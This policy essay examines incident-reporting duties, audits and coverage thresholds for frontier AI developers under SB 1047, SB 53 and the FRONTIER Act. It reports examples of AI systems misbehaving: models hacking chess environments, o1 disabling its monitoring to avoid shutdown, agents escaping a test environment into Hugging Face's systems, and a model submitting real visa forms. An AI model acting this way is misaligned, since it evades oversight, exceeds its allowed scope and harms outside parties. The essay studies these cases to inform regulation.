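# Incident reporting, compulsory oversight bodies and outside audits for AI hazards that are not yet defined

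## What are these duties, and why impose them before the hazard is defined?

Legislators have imposed, or proposed to impose, three duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems: incident reporting, compulsory membership of an oversight body and outside auditing. A reporting duty requires a developer to tell a public authority when something goes wrong with one of its systems. A membership duty requires it to join a body that supervises the industry and to obey that body's rules. An audit duty requires it to let independent auditors examine its safety practices and sometimes the systems themselves. California enacted the first American law of this kind in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar ones.

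Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have long had reporting systems. AI adds a difficulty because nobody can list in advance which behaviours of an advanced system will prove dangerous. A legislator who wants to hear about such behaviours must therefore write a reporting duty without being able to specify them.

### Basic terms

A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. An *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, and a *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, inside a sealed computer network. The hazard is that the seal has a flaw which the agent is able and inclined to exploit. If the agent starts to escape but a firewall stops it, the event is a near miss, and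 if the agent gets out, the event is an incident. Whether the developer must report either event depends on the *trigger*, the condition in a law that makes an event reportable. Statutes define "incident" in different ways, which greatly affects what developers must report.

The test in this example is *internal use*, meaning that a developer runs a model itself, including to train and test it, before or without releasing it publicly. Most large developers publish a *safety framework*, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks.

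Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Someone can therefore know of a hazard without being able to quantify the risk.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A hazard is *undefined* when nobody can state its form, threshold or severity at the time the law is drafted. A law that handles one of these gaps may fail on another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, collects test results that illustrate all three.

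Sometimes the behaviour itself is unknown in advance. Two models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, tried to win chess games by hacking the game environment. A legislator listing dangerous acts beforehand would be very unlikely to think of that.

In other cases the behaviour is easy to name, but nobody knows at what point it becomes dangerous. Help with making biological weapons is the standard example. Anthropic had promised in writing to apply stricter safeguards to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because, even with its own test results, it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

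Evaluators can measure a model's behaviour carefully and still not know how severe the resulting harm could be. In one test, they led OpenAI's o1 to believe that its operators were monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to switch off the monitoring in 5% of cases. The test measured how often the model did this, but not how much harm the same behaviour would do in a system with real powers. Bommasani and colleagues thought that such results probably showed no immediate risk but might foreshadow a later one.

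To write a prohibition, lawmakers need to know what causes the harm, what injury it does and how much exposure is tolerable. They knew all three about lead when they limited it to 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of children's products sold in the United States. A duty to produce information can be imposed with less knowledge. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, collects confidential reports of safety incidents, and its analysts can find patterns that no rule yet mentions. Such a duty still needs a trigger, and a badly chosen trigger will miss a hazard as surely as a badly written ban, although the mistake does less damage and is easier to correct.

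### The argument for acting early

The argument for imposing the duties now has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

The best-supported reason for imposing these duties early is that developers know more about their systems than governments do. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 large developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models after release. They also give examples from older industries. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly called such projections uncertain, and tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share those motives, and they acknowledge that many AI companies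 have themselves asked for transparency. Because the technology is so new, developers do not fully understand their own products, so a law that only makes them disclose what they know will leave gaps. Bommasani and colleagues therefore argue for independent assessors, who are more numerous and more varied than any company's staff and have no commercial tie to the result.

Evidence also tends to arrive late. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts on thin evidence may choose useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits for firm evidence may be unable to prevent the harm after a sudden jump in capability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, restates the dilemma a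 year into California's law. It presents the law as a way to ease the dilemma, because a duty to disclose generates the evidence that later policy will need.

The history of internet security offers some support for acting early. Specialists had warned about weak security on computer networks for years before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5% and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Policymakers responded to that incident without addressing the underlying design, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, its weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a reason to act while early choices are still open, but an opponent of early regulation can use the same history, since a poor early rule may last just as long.

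The third premise is that reporting costs little compared with prohibition. A company pays for a report only when an event occurs, and the state can ask for more paperwork for more serious events. Much of the information already exists inside the company. If the event turns out to be harmless, the company loses some hours of staff time, whereas a mistaken ban can keep a useful product off the market. The saving is larger for companies than for the state, which has to read the reports. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, expects mandatory cyber-incident reports to cost it billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues believe that the benefits far exceed such sums, although nobody has yet measured the costs or benefits for AI.

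Finally, reports should improve later rules. A regulator can define a reportable event by its result, such as injury, damage to property or financial loss, and so learn of hazards it never specified. It can then revise the criteria as reports accumulate. California's legislature has done this with the state's data breach law, widening the list of covered information several times.

This last premise creates a tension for anyone designing such a law. Bommasani and colleagues want criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen risks, but they also advise starting with a narrow, well-defined set of harms, because reporting systems in other fields have been overwhelmed by trivial reports. A system that starts narrow will catch mainly the hazards its designers already had in mind. It will catch others only if someone has the authority to widen it and enough information from other sources to do so.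 Underreporting makes this worse, since some evidence suggests that few people comply even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

Together, the premises support the reporting duty best. They support audits to the extent that auditors know what to look for. They support a compulsory oversight body indirectly, because somebody has to read the reports and revise the definitions. But Bommasani and colleagues think that existing agencies could often act on what the reports reveal without new AI-specific powers.

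### The case against, and the veto of SB 1047

Opponents made their case most fully in the summer of 2024, against California's SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required them to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, exposed developers to liability, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. The bill combined information duties with prohibitions, which matters for judging the attacks on it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the bare minimum and stressed that it set up no licensing regime.

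Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. They complained that it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms already visible, such as disinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Todd O'Boyle of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress said that the legislature was making law out of "science fiction fantasies" (Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*).

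The more serious objection was that the science was immature. In a letter to the speaker of the State Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, described AI safety as an unsolved technical problem. They wrote that the standards, benchmarks and tests on which the bill relied were underdeveloped and that researchers disagreed even about definitions, so the evidence could not support such a restrictive law. In an earlier letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats published, Zoe Lofgren had objected more specifically that the bill would hold companies to federal guidance that did not yet exist and tie their liability to it. On this view, an early rule wastes effort and also makes companies perform whatever tests happen to be available, which gives those tests unwarranted authority.

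The other main complaint was the burden on developers. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability without regard to fault. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signatories argued that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models rather than their development. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, feared that a developer who had tested a model properly would be held responsible for what others later did with a modified copy, and that this would drive out open-source work. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that if only a few large firms had to comply, as supporters said, those firms might shape the regulation to protect their position.

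These arguments don't apply equally to the three duties. The lack of standards is a strong objection to a ban on "unreasonable risk" and to liability, because a company would have to prove something that nobody can measure. It also has force against compulsory audits, since an auditor needs criteria. It is a weak objection to reporting. Two of the bill's leading critics, Lofgren and Eshoo, evidently agreed, since they praised the public reporting requirements that Wiener had added by amendment and supported the whistleblower protections.

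Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that only partly matched the lobbyists' (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that left them out might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not account for how people used a system, and applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he did not object to incident reports or audits as such.

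### The narrower law and the incidents of 2026

The California Report, the empirical work that Newsom had asked for, appeared in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study, and that evidence of models deceiving their testers had grown since their March draft. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law that autumn. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report certain incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but it drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the order of steps as deliberate, with structured transparency first and regulation later, once the evidence exists. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, saw the law as a blueprint for other governments.

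An early case came in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A California emergency-services official told legislators that the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, interviewed people who had fought over the first bill, SB 1047. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," said Wiener, who believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, also called the veto a mistake. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said, more modestly, that the state could by now have begun to work out compulsory audits.

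Newsom's spokesperson answered that the governor had signed SB 53, and that it was designed to be updated as threats evolved. Lofgren and her fellow signatory Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna still wants federal regulation, through an institute that would oversee reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the incident. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has called for a stronger SB 53.

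Nobody can check Wiener's counterfactual claim about his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he made it. The evidence now supports him on the narrower question of whether the risks were hypothetical. Ziosi and colleagues list unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks that have gone from hypothetical to documented concerns. The objection that the science is immature has held up better. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable systems, and judged the methods for anticipating misuse immature.

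California has since moved back towards the part of SB 1047 it dropped. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for the private organizations that would verify developers' safety practices and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

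## Which developers should owe these duties?

California's SB 53, like the laws that followed it in New York and Illinois, applies only to certain developers. If everyone who builds or uses AI had to report behaviour that nobody has yet described, millions of people would have to watch for something they could not recognise. Lawmakers therefore limit the duty to the companies most likely to be the first to encounter a new hazard, using a proxy because they cannot measure that likelihood directly. A ban on a known dangerous act needs no such limit, because it burdens only people who would otherwise commit the act.

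### What each proxy measures

The most common proxy is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators use such thresholds because they can track the resources needed for training on this scale, and because researchers had found that those resources roughly predict what the finished model can do. A regulator could therefore expect a more capable model before anyone had tested it.

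Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply and, loosely, how many people use its products. The state laws set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year. In California, a developer that exceeds the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents whatever its revenue, and one with revenue above $500 million has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Development spending indicates how much effort a company is putting into advanced AI, whether or not it has customers.

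Tested capability is the criterion closest to the danger, but it depends on someone running the test. In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that if a dangerous result brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. They add that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still dispute which results should cause alarm.

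An official can also designate models or companies case by case. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it also lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold. Designation lets officials respond to something unexpected, but only if they hear of it. Without published criteria, a developer can't know whether it is covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using criteria it has not specified.

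### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses a combination of compute, revenue and spending to determine which developers it covers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. As of early September, it had not moved past referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also owe the duties of the tiers below.

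| Tier | Who is in it | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model when deploying it; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million *and* spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department; send it regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
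| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion *and* spent at least $10 billion in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The dollar figures include a company's affiliates. The middle tier's revenue figure of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, far below the states' figure.

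The tiers close a gap in the sponsors' earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, which sorted developers by revenue alone. Under that draft, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could have trained frontier models without owing any duties. The lowest tier of the new bill has no revenue condition, so such a laboratory must report critical safety incidents.

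The correction is only partial, however, because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending figures to enter a higher tier. A laboratory without revenue stays in the lowest tier however much it spends, and would owe no safety framework and no audit. It would owe a public report on a model only when it *deploys* the model, which the bill defines as making it available to a third party. If such a laboratory kept its model for its own use, it would owe the government incident reports and almost nothing else, although the Commerce Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, described the bill as tying coverage to research and development spending, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That isn't accurate for this kind of laboratory, because its tier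 still depends on revenue. Deleting the revenue condition from the two higher tiers would close the rest of the gap.

### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies show how much depends on the choice of proxy.

Alder is a large incumbent. Over three years it has earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on AI development, and it trained its largest model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Birch is a laboratory with rich investors and no revenue. It spends $2 billion a year, has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses that model only internally.

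Cedar has twenty employees and sells $4 million of services a year. It starts from an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Another company trained that model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Cedar fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) to break into clients' networks and find their weak points.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ operations | Caught | Caught | Unclear |
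| Revenue above $500 million a year | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Development spending above $1 billion a year | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Tested capability | Caught if someone tests and finds a danger | The same, but no outsider has the model | The same; its hacking skill is the likeliest finding |
| Case-by-case designation | Likely | Only if an official knows of the model | Unlikely before an accident |
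| FRONTIER Act | Highest tier | Lowest tier | Lowest tier or none |

It is unclear whether Cedar is a frontier developer because of how the bill counts operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, the other company's operations count toward Cedar's total, which makes Cedar, a firm of twenty people, a frontier developer. On the other, only Cedar's own computing counts, and it owes none of these duties. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write criteria for a "substantial modification", but it defines that term as a change in how a model is deployed, which does not settle whose operations count.

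### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers as organizations instead of relying on the properties of particular models. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

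Much of their argument concerns dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly autonomous model without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with it, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. A duty that applies only to individual models would miss all of these cases.

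Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies, since the safety of a widely used system depends on constant monitoring by the company that runs it. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, because once a pill has left the factory, its maker's later actions rarely make it more dangerous. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

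Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models, so a law that requires disclosure for each new one has to say which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a covered company regularly disclose any new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it trains, stores or deploys. The company would also disclose any major decision made between reports that was likely to raise capability or risk substantially. This suits a law about undefined hazards because the company can report what it has learned without first fitting it into a legal category.

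A company could try to escape these duties by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long been able to treat related companies as one, and that the few firms at the frontier would struggle to hide such a scheme. Their reply is sound, but it depends on careful drafting. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) counts any person that controls another "directly or indirectly" as an affiliate. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that a company owns directly, which Congress presumably doesn't intend.

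### Why compute is a weak gate

The FRONTIER Act only partly adopts this approach. Many of its duties concern the whole company, but a developer enters even the highest tier only after training a model above the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step, but one that still has the faults of the compute test.

They illustrate those faults with models that OpenAI released from September 2024 onward. The o1 model improved on earlier ones through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers, and by using more computing power when answering users' questions. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those fields a few months later. A developer could also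 run dozens of small models together on one task. If none of them passed the threshold, the FRONTIER Act would not cover that developer, however much it spent.

Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release, and lawmakers must decide whether to count the operations each of these uses. If states decided differently, the same threshold would cover different models in each state, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below it.

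The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this criticism by counting the computing used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, though not the computing a model uses to answer questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set today, so the compute test will probably keep identifying today's leading companies. It is less reliable for identifying newcomers that reach the same capability with less computing, and these are the developers a regulator most needs to be warned about.

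### Whether incumbents will draw the boundary

Lofgren and Eshoo worried that a few regulated firms might shape the rules in SB 1047 in their own favour, and the same concern applies to thresholds. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this was one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan appeared alongside the blueprint. Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

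These facts show access to lawmakers, but they do not show that the companies chose the figures. The FRONTIER Act also puts its heaviest costs on the largest firms, so it is poorly suited to driving out small rivals. Companies near a threshold have a more specific interest in the figures, since a modest increase would release them from an audit or from a permanent outside assessor.

### Open-weight, foreign and smaller developers

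Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that drawing the line at frontier developers leaves out much of the danger. Their paper, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, addresses New York's RAISE Act. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face that summer. The worm was a demonstration, not an attack, but it is good evidence that a serious hazard need not involve a frontier developer. Hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents were already in circulation by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

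Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting. They would also extend reporting along the whole supply chain, because the original developer of an open-weight model cannot see what happens on other people's computers. A wider duty would reach businesses that build or run agents, but nobody can expect someone who writes a malicious worm to report it. The wider duty would also increase the risk that trivial reports overwhelm the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous systems behind the frontier, and suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

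The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem only in limited ways. The public may report critical safety incidents, but the Commerce Department need not review these reports. An emergency order against a model also covers modified copies and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who downloaded the model before the order could apparently keep using it.

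The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", whatever its nationality, but it might be hard to enforce against foreign developers. It does not require them to appoint a representative in the United States, whereas the EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one in the EU. A fine against a company with no American office or assets might therefore be impossible to collect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law exempts universities and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in that state, and that California's law has no such geographical limit.

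Some well-known foreign companies are exempt because their models fall below the size threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses outside estimates to place both Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada below 10²⁶ operations. The paper also studies the reverse problem of governments whose citizens use models built abroad. Of the jurisdictions it examines, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The others mostly regulate the businesses and platforms that use AI locally, which are easier to reach but know less about the model.

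### Who can move the line

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. This restriction conflicts with the bill's own criteria, which require the Under Secretary to aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is normally a reason to lower a compute threshold.

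The European Commission may raise or lower the EU's compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York has authorized a new office in its Department of Financial Services to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

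The federal bill would also limit the states' power to cover developers below its own threshold. One provision would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning incident reports, audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the provision's targets. For this provision, a developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, regardless of size. A state could not require incident reports from a small developer exempt from federal reporting, but it could still regulate businesses that deploy AI. New York could therefore adopt the part of Matias and Zhang's proposal that concerns deployers.

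## What can set off a report if the dangerous behaviour cannot be named?

A law that defines which developers must report must also define what they have to report. Legislators and regulators can choose from six kinds of trigger. Only one, a list of named behaviours, requires them to describe the danger in advance. The other five depend on the harm an event caused, a limit the system broke, whether the developer was surprised, the importance of the information, or the date.

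### Harm that has already happened

A harm trigger makes an event reportable once the system has caused a certain kind of injury or amount of damage. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the California, New York and Illinois laws depend on actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

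The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, also considered a definition based on harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written for a workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories of AI incident. An attack on an AI system would count even if it only put the system in imminent danger. Misuse or malfunction would count only if it had caused harm, and officials might narrow that further to harm to national security or public safety. The paper's examples of malfunction included *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacking often harms nobody, so the definition would exclude many cases of it.

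Harm can trigger a report, and it is relatively hard to hide because the injured party can complain. But the report comes too late for the first victims. If the threshold is very high, the government may also learn nothing new from the report. Arnold and Llerena note that officials and the public would already know about an event with massive damage or loss of life. A lower threshold, such as a single injury, covers events that might otherwise stay private. Somebody must then show that the AI system caused the injury, which is difficult if, say, a person acted on a model's bad advice weeks after receiving it.

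### A list of named behaviours

A list makes certain conduct reportable even if nobody is hurt. The remaining category in the three state laws, for example, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, subject to further conditions. A company can build monitors for the behaviours on a list, and a regulator can check whether the monitors work.

It is often harder than it looks to tell whether a named behaviour, such as deception, has occurred. In the Hugging Face break-in, which Arnold and Llerena discuss, OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to their test. They may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every available means of solving the task. Public accounts did not reveal whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. If deception is on the list of reporting triggers, the company has to answer such questions before it knows whether it must report,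 even though the report is meant to get them investigated. Arnold and Llerena conclude that deception or loss of control should be sufficient for a report but not necessary.

A list also misses whatever its drafters didn't imagine. Broad entries reduce this problem. Raunak and Cihon's slides included "reward hacking" two months before the break-in, and the term arguably covers the break-in, since the agents were trying to get a better score. But companies need more judgement to apply broader entries, and the list loses the clarity that was its main advantage.

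### A breach of the operator's own limits

A control trigger compares what the system did with the limits its operator had set. The federal government defined one in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

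Under this definition, a *control incident* occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is *uninstructed* if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

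NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that hacks another company causes both kinds of incident, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows why this trigger suits undefined hazards. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. A harm trigger would probably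 have missed the episode, and a legislator would be unlikely to list it among dangerous acts. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident, because the model crossed from its practice environment into a live government process. For this trigger to apply, the operator only had to tell the model where to work, without foreseeing that it might submit visa forms.

The definition leaves out actions that an attacker directs, such as through *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. Hoefer defends the distinction because an agent being tricked is a very different event from an agent crossing a boundary unprompted.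 The distinction helps analysts, but a legal trigger based on it would require a company to diagnose the cause before deciding whether to report, even though the victim suffers the same damage either way.

A reporting rule triggered by control incidents also leaves out dangers that arise while a model stays within its limits. Suppose a developer asks a model to design a pathogen in an authorised test, and the model is alarmingly good at it. The model has obeyed its instructions, so there is no control incident, although the government would certainly want to know about the result.

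A company could also report fewer incidents by setting looser limits on its agents. The words "explicit or implicit" offer some protection, because a regulator could argue that an agent broke a limit any sensible operator would have assumed. The word "significant" is still a difficulty, because agents run into small restrictions all the time, and NIST, NSA and CISA have left a severity scale for future work.

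For now the definition has no legal force, because the practices are voluntary. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices recommend that companies first meet their legal reporting duties and then share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. A legislature that wanted to require reports of control incidents could adopt the wording, but it would have to define "significant".

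### Surprise

American drug regulation uses surprise as a trigger for reports. Section 314.80 of the federal drug regulations requires the company behind a marketed drug to report every serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning about it. The online text of the rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, defines "serious" and "unexpected".

A reaction is *serious* if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events may count if they could lead to one of those outcomes without treatment. A reaction is *unexpected* if the drug's current labelling does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. A more severe or more specific form of a listed reaction is also unexpected. If the labelling mentions only hepatitis, for example, the company must report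 the death of liver tissue.

This rule reverses the approach of listing the behaviours to report, because the labelling lists what is already known and companies must report serious events that are missing from it. It also avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation, since a company must generally report a reaction whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. In studies carried out after approval, however, the company must report a reaction quickly only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

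An AI law could treat a developer's published report on a model as the equivalent of a drug's labelling. The developer would then have to report any serious behaviour that the published report did not describe. A developer could try to evade this by publishing a sweeping warning that the model "may take unintended actions", so that nothing would count as unexpected. Adopting the drug rule's treatment of more specific reactions would help, because a general warning would then not cover a specific event such as filing visa applications. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reviews a drug's labelling, whereas AI developers write their own model reports. A model in internal use may have no published report, so every serious behaviour would be unexpected. Requiring a report each time might be right for a new model, but it would produce many reports.

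The requirement that a reaction be serious would also rule out many near misses. The drug rule defines "life-threatening" by the reaction as it occurred, and expressly excludes a reaction that might have caused death had it been more severe. An AI version would need a different filter, such as a breach of a security boundary or evidence of a dangerous capability.

A trigger based on surprise also works poorly for known problems that are getting worse. The FDA once required fast reports when a reaction became more frequent, but it revoked that requirement in June 1997, according to the Federal Register (1997). Cases of a known reaction still reach the agency in periodic reports, but a rise in their number does not by itself trigger a fast report. Under a comparable AI rule, regulators would be slow to learn that a model had gone from breaking out of its limits once in 10,000 runs to once in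 100.

Limiting reports to serious and unexpected events can still leave too many. Contract Pharma, a trade publication, describes many uninformative reports under a related rule, under which reports also went to investigators and institutional review boards. The FDA blamed ambiguous wording about when a reaction was "associated with the use of the drug", and issued a new rule to reduce the proportion of useless reports.

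### Importance for judgements of risk

U.S. law on industrial chemicals can require a report even when no incident has occurred. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical to immediately inform the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They are exempt only if they actually know that the agency has been adequately informed.

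Under the EPA's guidance in the Federal Register (2003), a risk is substantial if it causes "considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is. Companies may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. For the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, likelihood matters relatively little, and the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. A laboratory result can therefore be reportable before anyone has fallen ill. A similar rule for AI would cover a model that excels at designing pathogens in an authorised test.

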